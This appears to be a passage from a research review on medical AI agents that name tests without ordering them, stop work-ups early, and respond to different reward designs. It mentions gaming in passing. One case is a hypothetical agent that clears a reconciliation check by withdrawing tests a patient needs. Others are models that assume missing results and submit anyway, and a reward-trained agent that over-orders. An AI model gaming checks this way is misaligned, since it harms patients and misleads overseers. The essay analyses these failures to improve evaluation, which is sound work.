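The cause of the drop is less clear. An agent may not have identified the right test, or it may have reached the limit of ten turns per run. Chen and colleagues don't report how often an agent mentioned a test but didn't order it. Adding an action also makes a run longer, because the agent has to use turns to get information it was previously given, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more choice from that of more steps.

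Their count of repeated actions suggests that strong models remember what they have already ordered over a handful of turns. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never ordered the same test twice for a patient, while the small model Qwen2.5-7B repeated a test about once for every two patients. In WARD's much longer runs, 14% to 31% of each model's calls repeated an earlier attempt without any new evidence. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, and an agent that receives no result has more reason to try again.

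### Sicker patients need more tests

Even a clear link between longer work-ups and missing orders wouldn't prove that length causes the omissions. Patients who need many tests tend to have more complicated illnesses, longer records and more unusual tests, and any of these could make an agent lose orders.

Suppose 100 patients with simple problems need two tests each and 100 with complicated problems need five. An agent orders 98% of the tests for the simple patients and 94% for the complicated ones, regardless of where a test comes in the work-up. The execution rate will be lower in long work-ups than in short ones, 94% compared with 98%, even though length didn't cause the difference.

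Sorting the tests by position doesn't solve the problem, because later tests appear riskier even though no patient's risk changes. The agent orders 96% of first and second tests, which come from both groups, but only 94% of third, fourth and fifth tests, which all come from the complicated patients.

A researcher could look only at patients with five tests and compare the first with the fifth. That removes the differences between patients but leaves differences between tests. Agents probably start with common, urgent tests such as a blood count and get to the specialised ones later, and a specialised test may be harder to order wherever it comes. (An agent may also request fewer tests in later rounds, which shortens the work-up without creating any missing orders.)

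An experiment could remove both problems by changing the number of outstanding tests for the same patient. The agent would work up a complicated patient and write a plan that requests, for example, eight tests. Researchers would then save the run and make several copies. In each copy, the harness would leave one, three, five or all eight orders to the agent, place any others itself and tell the agent which ones it had placed. A random draw would decide which tests remained. The patient, the record and the plan would be identical in every copy, and over many runs each test would appear equally often in short and long lists.

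If the risk per test is constant, the execution rate for the remaining tests should be the same in every group, and only the share of complete encounters should fall as the lists get longer. If the risk rises with the number of outstanding tests, the execution rate should also fall. To study the effect of position, the researchers could shuffle the order in which the plan lists the tests.

Researchers could then look for the cause with the method that Sinha and colleagues used on their adding task. They could leave one test outstanding and fill the history with irrelevant searches to isolate the effect of a long history. They could edit the history so that the agent seemed to have missed earlier orders to test for self-conditioning. In another group, the harness could show the agent an up-to-date list of outstanding tests at every turn. If the list prevented most of the lost orders in long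 work-ups, the likely cause would be that the agent loses track of outstanding tests. Tests with prerequisites would need a separate group because the agent can't order them all at once.

The harness should also record whether the agent places its orders together or one at a time. An agent with eight outstanding tests might order them all in a single reply, so no test would come later than another. MedicalOS requested one examination at a time and waited for the result. An agent could lose orders in one design and not in the other, so the experiment should include both.

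Detecting a fall in the execution rate from 97% to 94% with 80% probability requires at least 750 requested tests in each group. The groups with one outstanding test would need the most runs, because each run would supply only one observation.

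## Agents that stop before the work-up is complete

A long work-up gives an agent more chances to fail to order a test, but ending the work-up early can leave several tests unordered at once. In many simulations, submitting a diagnosis ends the run. Suppose the agent treating the 58-year-old with abdominal pain submits "probable pancreatitis, needs lipase and an ultrasound" without having ordered either test. It gets no further turn to order them, so both remain recommendations to whoever reads the diagnosis.

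An agent that never thought of lipase, or decided against it, would have the same list of orders as one that recommended the test but didn't order it. This wouldn't count as a missing order, because the agent never requested the test in its text. Such cases may explain some of the guideline tests that Hager and colleagues' models omitted.

### Pressure to give an answer

Doctors use the term "premature closure" for settling on a conclusion without enough information. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) gave five leading models medical exam questions with the correct option removed. On one set of 500 questions, the models still picked an answer 55% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Prompts that stressed safety lowered the rates but didn't eliminate the problem. The multiple-choice format prompts models to pick an option,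 though, so the rates may be lower when a model can order a test instead.

Some prompts also encourage agents to stop. The prompt in *MedAction* (2026) allows at most eight turns and states that a focused work-up usually takes two to four tests and that ordering more "rarely changes the diagnosis". As in Liu and colleagues' harness, a reply without a tool call counts as a signal to stop.

*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatry benchmark, measures early stopping directly. It reveals each case in sections, ends the case when the model commits to a diagnosis, and compares that point with the point where psychiatrists judged the information sufficient.

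### The blood-cancer study

The most detailed evidence on agents that must request their own information comes from a study of blood cancer. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult cases that a haematologist had written for the study. Each case has three rounds: a first visit, the hospital work-up, and a final stage in which genetic results and the full treatment history become available. On each turn, the model either requests one item of information or ends the round by submitting a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

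Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%. The overall score gives equal weight to the diagnosis, the alternatives and the treatment plan. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.2% on diagnosis alone. The newest models in the study date from February 2026, and later ones may do better.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests per case | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
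| Share of available information obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
| Average score | 58.0% | 55.1% | 51.2% |
| Diagnosis fully correct | 48.7% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Diagnosis wrong | 17.0% | 6.7% | 11.6% |

Models that obtained more of the available information scored higher (R = 0.69), but this strong correlation doesn't show that more requests would have raised a given model's score. A stronger model may both ask better questions and make better use of the answers. The scoring also creates some of the correlation, because the correct answers in round 3 include genetic findings that a model can usually learn only by requesting them. There were exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which averaged fewer requests per round than GLM 4.7 (4.3 versus 5.6) but scored higher (64.8% versus 50.3%). A more direct test would give each model the information it had failed to request and measure how much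 its score improved.

The models' written reasoning showed little sign of the gaps in their work-ups. Braitsch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 grade the reasoning of 17 models on a ten-point scale adapted from one for doctors' notes. The average score was 8.2, and 91.1% of scores reached 6, the threshold for high quality. The abstract describes the reasoning scores as "decorrelated" from accuracy, but the results section reports a moderate correlation across models (R = 0.56). The grader found reasoning errors in only 8.8% of evaluations, but the researchers had not included incomplete work-ups in the list of errors. A model could therefore get a high reasoning score by arguing carefully from incomplete evidence.

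### Tests that the models named and never requested

Two of the published reasoning excerpts show how an agent that stops early can leave a needed test unordered. In one, GPT-OSS 20B was treating a 32-year-old woman with lymphoma. It wrote that it needed to request a test for rearrangements in three genes, and that a positive result would call for intensive treatment. It then wrote that it didn't have the result, assumed the test would be negative, and submitted a plan for standard chemotherapy. The test would have shown two of the rearrangements.

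In the other case, Kimi K2 Thinking assessed a 78-year-old man in septic shock. Its plan listed blood cultures, a blood count and a chest X-ray, but it submitted a diagnosis of pneumonia without requesting any of them. The blood count would have pointed to leukaemia. Starting treatment at once was sensible, but a doctor would normally send the blood tests at the same time.

The study's scoring may encourage models to recommend tests they don't order. A treatment plan can include diagnostic steps, and a model gets credit for naming the right ones, so writing "blood count" in the plan can earn points even if the model never requested one. Braitsch and colleagues don't count how often a model named a test without requesting it.

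### How far the rules produced the fall

Braitsch and colleagues suggest that requests fell in round 3 partly because models handle long conversations poorly, and a case's history can exceed 10,000 tokens by then. But that is fairly short for models of this generation, and the study's instructions are a likelier cause of at least part of the fall. In round 3, the researchers told the models that this was the final round and asked for a definitive diagnosis and treatment plan. Several models took this to mean that they could no longer make requests, although they still could.

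Kimi K2 Thinking, working on a case of leukaemia, described the chromosome analysis as critical and then decided that the wording meant it should answer immediately. GLM 4.7 planned to request a treatment history and a heart scan, and then dropped both for a similar reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro considered asking for the genetic results but concluded, "So it seems I can't request. I must solve." It went on to treat a mutation in the FLT3 gene as confirmed and chose a drug that targets it. The patient's actual mutation was in a different gene, TP53, and the genetic results would have shown it. (The Gemini text is a summary of the model's reasoning by a smaller model, so the wording may not be exact.)

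The rules also made requests unrewarding, since only 58.8% produced information. Of the rest, 15.2% were for something that would become available in a later round, 17.2% were invalid, and 8.8% led to a suggestion to request a similar item. The software cancelled the case after too many wrong requests.

A log from GLM 5 shows the effect. The patient was a 75-year-old man with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, who had low blood counts and new spinal fractures. The model had already requested a marrow biopsy, and the software had replied that it wasn't available in round 1. The model proposed requesting it again because "we're in a later round", but it wasn't. It then listed its turns to work out which round it was in. Of its 11 requests, four had produced results. It had requested myeloma protein tests four times under different names, and the software had refused each time. At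 the end of the list, the model concluded that it might still be in round 1.

More persistence would not have helped GLM 5, because the biopsy became available only after the model had submitted its round 1 diagnosis. The model was right to stop there, and in round 3 it correctly identified both the myeloma and a second marrow disease. In a hospital, an agent could order the biopsy on the first day and wait for the report. A model whose requests often fail in the first two rounds may also make fewer in the third, although nobody has tested this.

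The rules can't fully explain the models' requests, because all 32 models saw the same instructions, yet Grok 4 made 3.4 requests per case in round 3 and GPT-5 Mini made 1.0. Models also left about 43% of the available information unrequested in each of the first two rounds, when no prompt mentioned a final round. The study is therefore better evidence that models often stop while useful information is still available than that they become less likely to request it as a case goes on. Running round 3 again without the words "final round" would show how much of the fall in requests came from that wording.

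### When fewer tests do no harm to the diagnosis

An agent that stops early isn't always worse at diagnosis. The agents in *MIMIC-Note-Extract* choose from 19 possible diagnoses. They can examine the patient, read the history and order tests for up to ten rounds of tool calls, after which the software prompts them to stop and answer. The researchers ran two of the models with different amounts of reasoning.

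The table gives each model's diagnostic accuracy across all conditions and its laboratory coverage for pancreatitis. Coverage is the share of 342 patients with pancreatitis for whom the agent obtained at least one result each for inflammation, pancreatic enzymes and disease severity. Excessive calls are those that were repeats or exceeded a request limit.

| Model and reasoning | Calls per case | Malformed calls | Excessive calls | Pancreatitis coverage | Accuracy |
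| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, minimal | 6.95 | 2.01% | 1.85% | 94.4% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, minimal | 7.21 | 1.89% | 10.16% | 78.7% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, high | 3.73 | 0.92% | 0.39% | 47.1% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3.6 35B, none | 3.61 | 2.75% | 0.72% | 52.3% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.6 35B, on | 2.95 | 5.30% | 0.16% | 19.9% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 2B, none | 9.09 | 8.10% | 30.64% | 3.2% | 51.3% |

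With more reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made about half as many calls and covered far fewer of the pancreatitis tests, yet its overall accuracy rose by 2.3 points. Excessive calls made up only about a fifth of the reduction. Qwen3.6 also made fewer calls when it reasoned, but its accuracy fell by one point. The smallest model made the most calls and had by far the lowest coverage, so making many calls doesn't guarantee a thorough work-up.

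The Gemini result doesn't show that the skipped tests were unnecessary. The accuracy figure covers every condition in the benchmark, so the gain may have come from patients who didn't have pancreatitis. The benchmark also scores only the diagnosis. If the 58-year-old's lipase is high, an agent could diagnose pancreatitis and get full marks without checking her calcium or kidney function, but her doctors need such results to judge how ill she is and decide how to treat her.

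More reasoning hurt performance much more in a different experiment. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), Feng, Lu and colleagues revealed 1,050 published cases one observation at a time, and the model could either wait for the next observation or choose one of ten diagnoses. Three other models had marked the point where the evidence ruled out all nine wrong answers. With reasoning switched on, seven models answered before that point in 94.1% to 99.7% of cases. Switching it on raised Qwen3.8-27B's share of early answers from 36.6% to 94.1% and lowered its accuracy on the cases it answered from 72.9% to 36.8%.

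When Feng and colleagues blocked early answers until the marked point, accuracy on the affected cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Some gain was inevitable because the models saw more evidence, but its size shows how much accuracy they lost by answering early. These were unusual cases from medical journals. The patients in MIMIC-Note-Extract had common conditions such as pneumonia and appendicitis, which may be why stopping early made so little difference there.

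A model can also wait too long. Claude Opus 4.8 answered early in only 11.3% of Feng and colleagues' cases, but in 59.8% it never answered, which counted as a failure. The models in this experiment received evidence on a fixed schedule and didn't order tests, so the results measure when a model stops, not whether it places its orders. In WARD, by contrast, models often failed to wait for pending results.

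### What another test is worth

Many agents, like MedicalOS, stop when they are confident enough. *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) gives the decision to a second agent, which reviews the evidence and ends testing once confidence is sufficient. But confidence in a diagnosis doesn't determine whether another test is worthwhile. That depends on whether the result could change what the doctors do, how much the change would help, and what the test costs the patient in money, delay and harm:

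```
value of a test =  average loss if the doctors act now
                 - average loss if they act on the result
                 - cost, delay and harm of the test
```

Suppose the 58-year-old has either pancreatitis or ordinary gallstone pain, and the agent estimates a 20% chance of pancreatitis. All the numbers here are invented. A lipase test detects 90% of pancreatitis cases and is falsely high in 5% of patients with gallstone pain. The penalty is 100 points for sending her home with pancreatitis, 10 points for admitting her without it, and half a point for the blood draw and the wait.

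| Plan | Loss from missed pancreatitis | Loss from needless admission | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send her home | 0.20 × 100 = 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Admit her | 0 | 0.80 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Test lipase and admit her only if it is high | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 | 2.4 |

Without a test, the better plan is to admit her, which loses 8 points on average. The lipase test is therefore worth 8 − 2.4 − 0.5 = 5.1 points, so the agent should order it.

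If her lipase is high, the chance of pancreatitis rises to 82% (0.18 / 0.22), and her doctors admit her. Suppose the agent's plan also calls for a CT scan, which carries a 3-point penalty for money, radiation and risk from the contrast dye. There is still an 18% chance that the admission is needless, which is an average loss of 1.8 points. Even a perfect scan could prevent only that 1.8-point loss, so the agent should remove the CT from its plan before it submits. If it stops with the request still in the text, the result is a missing order for a test she didn't need.

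A rule based on confidence would get one of these decisions wrong. The agent gave an 80% probability that she didn't have pancreatitis before the lipase test, and an 82% probability that she did afterwards. Its confidence barely changed, but a perfect CT would have been worth 5 points (8 − 3) before the test and isn't worth ordering now. Considering another disease could change the decision again. With a 3% chance of a perforated ulcer and a loss of 100 points for missing it, a scan could save up to about 3 more points and would be worth ordering.

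The calculation depends on accurate probabilities, and models estimate these badly. Feng and colleagues compared models' confidence with how often they were right. For Qwen3.8-27B, the average gap was 31 percentage points without reasoning and 74 with it. An agent this overconfident would undervalue almost any further test.

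## Software and training that get orders placed

Better estimates of what a test is worth would help an agent decide which tests to order, but it would still have to place the orders. Software can help by comparing the agent's plan with the record before the run ends, or by letting the agent choose and order a test in a single step. Developers can also train agents in simulated clinics that reward them for obtaining the right tests. Most of the evidence for these remedies concerns diagnostic accuracy, so it shows only indirectly whether they would keep agents from failing to place orders.

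### Checking the plan against the record

Hospitals already reconcile medications by comparing the drugs a patient takes at home with the ones doctors have prescribed. When an agent tries to finish, software could similarly compare the tests the agent recommended with the ones it ordered. In a harness like the one Liu and colleagues built, this check would run whenever the model replies without a tool call, which would otherwise end the run.

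```
when the agent tries to finish:
    R     =  tests that its text says the patient needs now
    O     =  orders in the patient's record
    open  =  tests in R that no order in O would answer,
             except those the agent has withdrawn with a reason
             or passed to a clinician
    if open is empty:  let the run end
    otherwise:         send the list to the agent and continue
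```

The software has to take O from the record, because a log that ends in a timeout can't show whether the server saved the order. A draft awaiting a doctor's signature should count as passed to a clinician, and an entry marked as a proposal shouldn't count as an order at all. The check also needs a limit, such as three rounds, after which the software sends whatever is still open to a clinician. Otherwise an agent that kept replying in text would never finish.

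Suppose the agent treating the 58-year-old with abdominal pain tries to finish with this plan: "Likely gallstone pancreatitis. Needs lipase, amylase, liver panel, calcium and abdominal ultrasound now. CT if pain persists after 48 hours." Of these tests, her record contains orders only for lipase and the liver panel, so the software sends amylase, calcium and the ultrasound back to the agent, which deals with each one.

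| Test in the plan | Order in the record | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lipase | Yes | Nothing more |
| Liver panel | Yes | Nothing more |
| Calcium | No | The agent orders it |
| Amylase | No | The agent withdraws it because lipase answers the same question |
| Ultrasound | No | The agent passes it to the night doctor because its tools can't book a scan |
| CT | No | The software leaves it out because the plan makes it conditional |

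Nobody has ordered the ultrasound yet, but a doctor now knows about it. The CT could still be overlooked, so the software might also set a reminder for 48 hours later.

Because withdrawing a test takes one sentence and ordering it takes a valid tool call, an agent might learn to clear the list by withdrawing tests that the patient needs. The execution rate would then look excellent without the patient being any better off. Anyone who runs such a check should count the withdrawals and have clinicians read the reasons given.

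The competition on doctor-patient conversations suggests that extraction is the weakest step. A program could overlook "send the usual bloods", and the agent would then finish without ordering them. It could also read "CT not needed at this stage" as a request for a CT. That mistake could be worse, because the agent might order the scan to satisfy the check.

When missing orders are rare, false requests can make most of a check's warnings wrong. Suppose agents write 1,000 requests and fail to order 30 of them, the 3% shortfall that the MedicalOS counts suggest. An extraction program finds 90% of the requests but also lists 50 that no agent made, none of which matches an order. The check then returns 27 real omissions and 50 false ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings are wrong. If the agents order every real omission and one in five of the false ones, patients get 27 tests they would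 have missed and 10 that nobody requested. With a 10% shortfall, the same program would return 90 real omissions and 50 false ones, so just over a third of the warnings would be wrong.

A harness could avoid much of this by requiring the agent to list its requests in a form, with a code for each test, before it can finish. The software would then compare one set of codes with another. The agent could still mention a test in its note but leave it off the form.

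Two experiments have tested parts of this procedure. Ghafouri's program reliably caught deleted calls, but it ran after the agent had finished and looked for actions the agent claimed to have taken. The checking software that Zhan, Zeng and colleagues added to a simulated record intervened during runs, but its generic error messages probably hurt one model's performance. A reconciliation check should therefore name each open test and list the ways to close it. Neither experiment shows how many missing orders the full procedure would recover.

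A trial of the full procedure would need a control group in which the agent gets an extra turn and a general reminder to check its work, since the extra turn alone might recover some orders. The trial should count needless orders and withdrawals as well as recovered tests.

### Making the choice the action

Another approach is to have the agent make decisions without writing any text, so it never writes a sentence like "she needs a lipase test." *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent, Decision2Care. Software gives a model the patient's findings so far and a menu of options. The model returns a probability for each option, and the software carries out the most probable one.

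In each round, the menu offers a physical examination, vital signs, laboratory tests, imaging, a review of the patient's medications, and the final diagnosis. If laboratory tests win, the model ranks groups of tests. It then gives a probability, for each test in a group, that the test should be ordered now, and the software orders those that reach 0.5. For the 58-year-old, with invented numbers, a round might look like this:

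```
next action      laboratory tests 0.71   imaging 0.18   diagnosis 0.11
order now?       lipase 0.93   calcium 0.55   amylase 0.31
software orders  lipase, calcium
```

This also works with an ordinary language model. Bao and colleagues mainly used Jev, a model built to return probabilities, but they also tried Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. They gave each option a letter and read off the probability that Qwen's next token would be that letter. Diagnostic accuracy was almost the same, at 87.2% with Qwen and 86.5% with Jev.

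Decision2Care can't produce a missing order in the sense used here, because it has no text in which to request a test without ordering it. It can still fail to choose a test the patient needs.

Bao and colleagues ran Decision2Care five times on each of 546 emergency admissions to one Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. On average, its diagnosis was correct in 59.3% of cases from the history alone and in 86.5% after the work-up. In 164 of the admissions, the history already included some information from the emergency department, so the 59.3% may be higher than it would be for patients who had just arrived. The researchers also tested MIRA-v2, a language-model agent that makes ordinary tool calls, with three different models. It scored between 86.1% and 91.7% but took more than 90 seconds per patient, compared with about two seconds for Decision2Care.

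The study also gives some idea of how much a lost order could reduce diagnostic accuracy. Decision2Care had obtained a lipase or amylase result for 37 patients with pancreatitis. When the researchers deleted those results and had the model diagnose the patients again, accuracy fell by 54 percentage points. Deleting any other kind of evidence from these patients' charts made no difference.

The agent finished without an enzyme result for 15 of the 52 patients with pancreatitis. One of the 15 had gallstones, like the 58-year-old. An ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the agent confidently diagnosed an inflamed gallbladder. It had never chosen laboratory tests from the menu, so the software never reached the question about lipase. When the researchers later added the patient's real lipase result, the diagnosis stayed the same, but the model's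 confidence fell low enough that the system would have referred the case to a clinician.

That case shows a weakness of menus with several levels. The agent can't choose a test on a lower level until it has chosen the category above it. The imaging menu has a similar problem, because its option to stop imaging removes scans from all later rounds. An agent that picks that option too early can no longer order a CT.

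The treatment results are more relevant to the problem of omitted orders. After the diagnosis, the software goes through 42 categories of medication and 100 groups of procedures, and the model gives a probability for each. Decision2Care ordered 97.0% of the treatments listed in the study's guideline-based rubrics, compared with 81.5% to 95.1% for MIRA-v2. Much of the difference was in supportive care, such as fluids and pain relief, which an agent can easily omit if nothing prompts it. But the study measured orders against the rubrics rather than the agents' own plans, so some of MIRA-v2's omissions may have been deliberate. With Claude Sonnet 5, MIRA-v2 came within two percentage points of Decision2Care.

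Considering every test on a list may also lead to unnecessary requests. Decision2Care requested 49.7% of the blood tests in the hospital's records, while MIRA-v2 requested 35.7% to 43.9%, depending on the model. But Decision2Care's selection was further from the hospital's on a measure that penalises an extra test twice as heavily as a missed one, so it must have requested more blood tests that the hospital hadn't run. The software applies the same threshold of 0.5 to every laboratory test, although missing a high lipase could do far more harm than an unnecessary blood draw. A lower threshold for cheap, urgent tests and a higher one for expensive tests would better fit the calculation of a test's value.

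Bao and colleagues tested the agent on past records, so an "order" revealed a result the hospital already had. In a hospital, the software would still have to send a valid entry to the record system and check that the server accepted it.

### Agents that work in a full record system

MIRA, the predecessor of MIRA-v2, sends its orders to a working FHIR server. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues built it on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and tested it on 574 emergency cases from the same Boston hospital (*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, 2026). MIRA interviews a simulated patient and has 11 tools for examinations, blood and urine tests, cultures, scans, drugs, operations and hospital admission.

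The blood-test tool accepts only 246 codes. While the model fills in the field, the software blocks any token that would lead to a code outside the list, so the model can't invent a test or write "high" where the server expects "urgent". This prevents many of the errors that got earlier agents' orders rejected, but the model can still choose a valid code for the wrong test.

MIRA can also call a tool named Plan, in which a separate reasoning model, o1-preview, reads the conversation, the results so far and the list of tools, then writes out the next steps. Reasoning before acting helped some models turn their judgements into tool calls in the experiments outside medicine, so planning may help here too. But the plan is text, and MIRA still has to make a separate call for each test in it. It could plan a lipase test, move on to the ultrasound and then admit the patient, which ends the run,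 without ever ordering lipase.

Four board-certified physicians and a mixed group of six, mostly trainees, worked through 311 of the cases with the same simulated patient and the same options. The table compares their results with MIRA's on those cases, except that MIRA's share of recorded blood tests comes from all 574 cases.

| | MIRA | Board-certified physicians | Mixed group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
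| Diagnosis correct | 87.8% | 78.1% | 71.1% |
| Recorded blood tests requested | 51.1% | 28.3% | 34.6% |

Ferber and colleagues conclude that an agent in the record system can turn clinical intent into structured actions. MIRA clearly did this often, since it could see a test result only by requesting it. But they compared its tests with the hospital's orders, which can't show how much of its own plan MIRA carried out. The average patient had about 36 recorded blood values, so the agent could occasionally skip a planned test with little effect on its scores.

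Researchers should be able to use the runs to measure how often MIRA plans a step but doesn't order it, because each plan comes before the requests it should lead to. They would have to exclude steps that later results made unnecessary and decide how to count partial orders. Ferber and colleagues left out ready-made panels to make the task harder, so a "liver panel" in the plan becomes several separate codes, and MIRA could select only some of them.

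In the published *Peer Review File*, the referees raised several objections that affect how far the results apply to real hospitals. When MIRA requested a test that the original doctors hadn't done, the system returned "N/A". Results also arrived without delay, and the laboratory never ran out of capacity. One referee suggested having a clinician play the part of the record system, introducing delays and supplying plausible results for tests nobody had run. That would also be a good way to study missing orders, because the agent would have to keep track of tests while it waited.

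Another referee called the simulated patient a "perfect historian", since its answers came from a discharge summary written by someone who already knew the whole case. The same referee noted that the dataset excluded ambiguous cases and argued that an agent is merely expensive if it is more accurate only because it orders more tests. In their reply and the final paper, Ferber and colleagues showed that the simulated patient didn't give away the diagnosis in any of 933 conversations. They also pointed out that MIRA's extra tests were cheap blood tests, not scans. That answers much of the concern about cost, but the simulated patient's histories are still tidier than real ones.

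Doctors also leave orders in text. In the first version of the study, physicians could write "Continue home meds", but the scoring gave credit only for drugs entered one by one. The agent matched 94.6% of the medications and the physicians 5.1%. A referee objected that the scoring measured obedience to a prompt, not clinical skill, and the researchers later gave credit for the phrase. The shorthand works in a hospital because a colleague knows to enter the drugs. An agent that writes "check lipase" may be following the same custom where no colleague will act on it.

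Microsoft's MAI-DxO also has to order tests to learn their results. It simulates a panel of physicians. *MedExAgent* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes it as five language models with roles such as planning, forming hypotheses and managing costs. Microsoft published its study of the system in *Science* in October 2026. According to Bao and colleagues' summary, MAI-DxO was more accurate than generalist physicians, both on published case records and on emergency cases from the same Boston hospital.

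MAI-DxO probably ordered most of the tests it needed, because a panel that often discussed important tests without ordering them would have struggled to outperform physicians. It could still have failed to order tests that mattered less to the diagnosis, such as those that guide treatment. Its cost-management role is a useful idea in any case, because a system that pushes agents to place more orders also needs a check on excessive ordering. Ferber and colleagues suggest adding a similar cost monitor to MIRA.

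### What training in a simulated clinic rewards

Developers can also change the model itself through reinforcement learning, in which the model works through many simulated cases and receives a score, called a reward, for each one. Training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely, so what the agent learns about ordering tests depends on what the reward measures.

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, first trained a simulator on 114,239 hospital records. Given a patient's history and diagnosis, it generates a plausible result for any test, including tests the original doctors never ran. They then trained an agent, DiagAgent, to work up patients in this simulator. Its reward has three parts:

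```
reward =  a * correct diagnosis
        + b * relevant tests
        + c * fewer turns
```

To measure the effect of the reward for tests, the researchers trained versions with and without it. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The reference tests are the ones the patient's real doctors ordered.

| Training | Turns per case | Share of reference tests requested | Share of requests that were in the reference | Diagnosis correct |
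| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0 | 8.6% | 17.8% | 16.9% |
| A few worked examples | 8.4 | 47.2% | 33.0% | 36.1% |
| Examples, then reward for diagnosis | 4.5 | 33.6% | 37.1% | 60.4% |
| Examples, then reward for diagnosis and tests | 5.5 | 47.3% | 46.0% | 61.5% |

When rewarded for diagnosis but not for tests, the agent became much more accurate but requested fewer of the tests that doctors had ordered. It had learned to skip tests it didn't need for the diagnosis, though the reward for fewer turns may also have shortened the work-ups. Adding a reward for tests restored the lost coverage but raised accuracy by only about one point, so an evaluation of diagnosis alone would have shown almost no benefit from it.

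Qiu and colleagues' simulator returns a result as soon as the agent recommends a test, so recommending a test is the same as ordering it. The experiment therefore shows that training can make an agent request more of the right tests, but not whether the agent would order them in a record system. One failed case suggests that agents neglect actions the reward leaves out. DiagAgent correctly worked up a woman with a ruptured ectopic pregnancy but didn't call for resuscitation or alert the surgeons, and its training had covered neither action.

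### When rewards teach over-ordering

MedExAgent separates text from orders more clearly. It talks to a simulated patient in ordinary sentences and requests tests through tool calls. Gao and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model first on sample conversations and then with this reward:

```
reward =  diagnosis score
        + 0.5 * match with the reference tool calls
        - 0.1 * cost of unnecessary tests
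```

Each test has a price rating and a discomfort rating, both from 1 to 3. The burden of an unnecessary test is the sum of the two ratings divided by 6. An unnecessary blood test in the lowest price band rates 1 for price and 2 for discomfort, so its burden is 0.5, which takes 0.05 off the reward. A correct diagnosis adds 1. Leaving aside the effect on the match score, the agent gains from an extra blood test of this kind only if the test raises its expected diagnosis score by more than 0.05.

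Without the penalty, any test that might improve the diagnosis even slightly looks worth ordering, because only its small effect on the match score could count against it. Gao and colleagues trained one version without the penalty and another without the match score. The table shows the results on case reports from medical journals.

| Version | Tests per case | Overlap with the reference tests (F1) | Diagnosis correct |
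| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full reward | 4.03 | 70.1% | 31.4% |
| No credit for matching tests | 1.99 | 59.2% | 20.3% |
| No penalty for cost | 9.51 | 64.8% | 9.4% |

Removing the penalty more than doubled the number of tests the agent ordered. This is the clearest evidence here that rewards can teach over-ordering, since the reward still favoured calls that matched the reference. On AgentClinic cases the agent hadn't seen in training, the number of tests rose from 3.05 to 7.68.

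Accuracy fell sharply even though the extra tests should have given the agent more information, probably because many runs ended without a diagnosis. Gao and colleagues also measured how similar each answer's wording was to the correct one. Even models that were usually wrong scored about 0.5, but the version without the penalty scored 0.16, and a score that low would be unlikely if it had answered most of the time. They suggest that the agent was trying to raise its diagnosis score by collecting as much information as possible. That alone doesn't explain why it did worse, but over-ordering may have used up the turns it needed to give an answer.

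The penalty for an unnecessary test also varies rather little. An unnecessary test with the highest price and the highest discomfort, such as a surgical biopsy, takes 0.10 off the reward, only twice as much as an unnecessary blood test. Few doctors would consider the biopsy only twice as bad.

Over many cases, an agent could also learn from the simulator to avoid good tests. If the agent orders an available test that isn't in the patient's file, the software returns "No significant findings". An agent that sensibly ordered lipase for a patient whose doctors had never measured it could get a false normal result and lose reward because the test counted as unnecessary.

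*TrustMed-RL* takes a different approach and makes the reward for a correct diagnosis depend on the evidence behind it. Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on cases of rare disease, many of which include scans or other medical images. Ordering an image and getting a specialist's report on it are separate steps. The reward for a diagnosis is:

```
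reward = d * ( 0.10 + 0.90 * sqrt(c) )
```

Here d is the credit for a correct diagnosis, from 0 to 1, and c is the share of the case's image records for which the agent has obtained a specialist's report. For a patient with four such records and a fully correct diagnosis, the reward rises like this:

| Reports obtained | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| 0 of 4 | 0.10 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.55 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.74 |
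| 3 of 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

This formula gives the agent no reward for a wrong diagnosis, however many reports it collects. Ordering an image without getting the report adds nothing to the reward, and neither does requesting the same report twice. The agent therefore can't earn credit by placing orders and ignoring the results, a failure that a simple check for missing orders would not detect.

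The trained model diagnosed 37.1% of 2,500 cases correctly, 12.4 percentage points more than a version that had only learned from examples. When a correct diagnosis counted only if the agent had obtained at least half of the available test evidence, the trained model scored 32.5% and GPT-4o scored 25.7%. About one in eight of the trained model's correct diagnoses therefore rested on less than half of the evidence.

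The formula may encourage needless imaging. The fourth report in the table is worth another 0.12 even if the first three have settled the diagnosis, and the formula subtracts nothing for cost or radiation. Limits on the length of each case restrain the agent somewhat. The formula may also give the agent too little incentive to order blood tests, because c counts only records with images. Ordering lipase for the 58-year-old would earn credit only if it helped the agent reach the right diagnosis.

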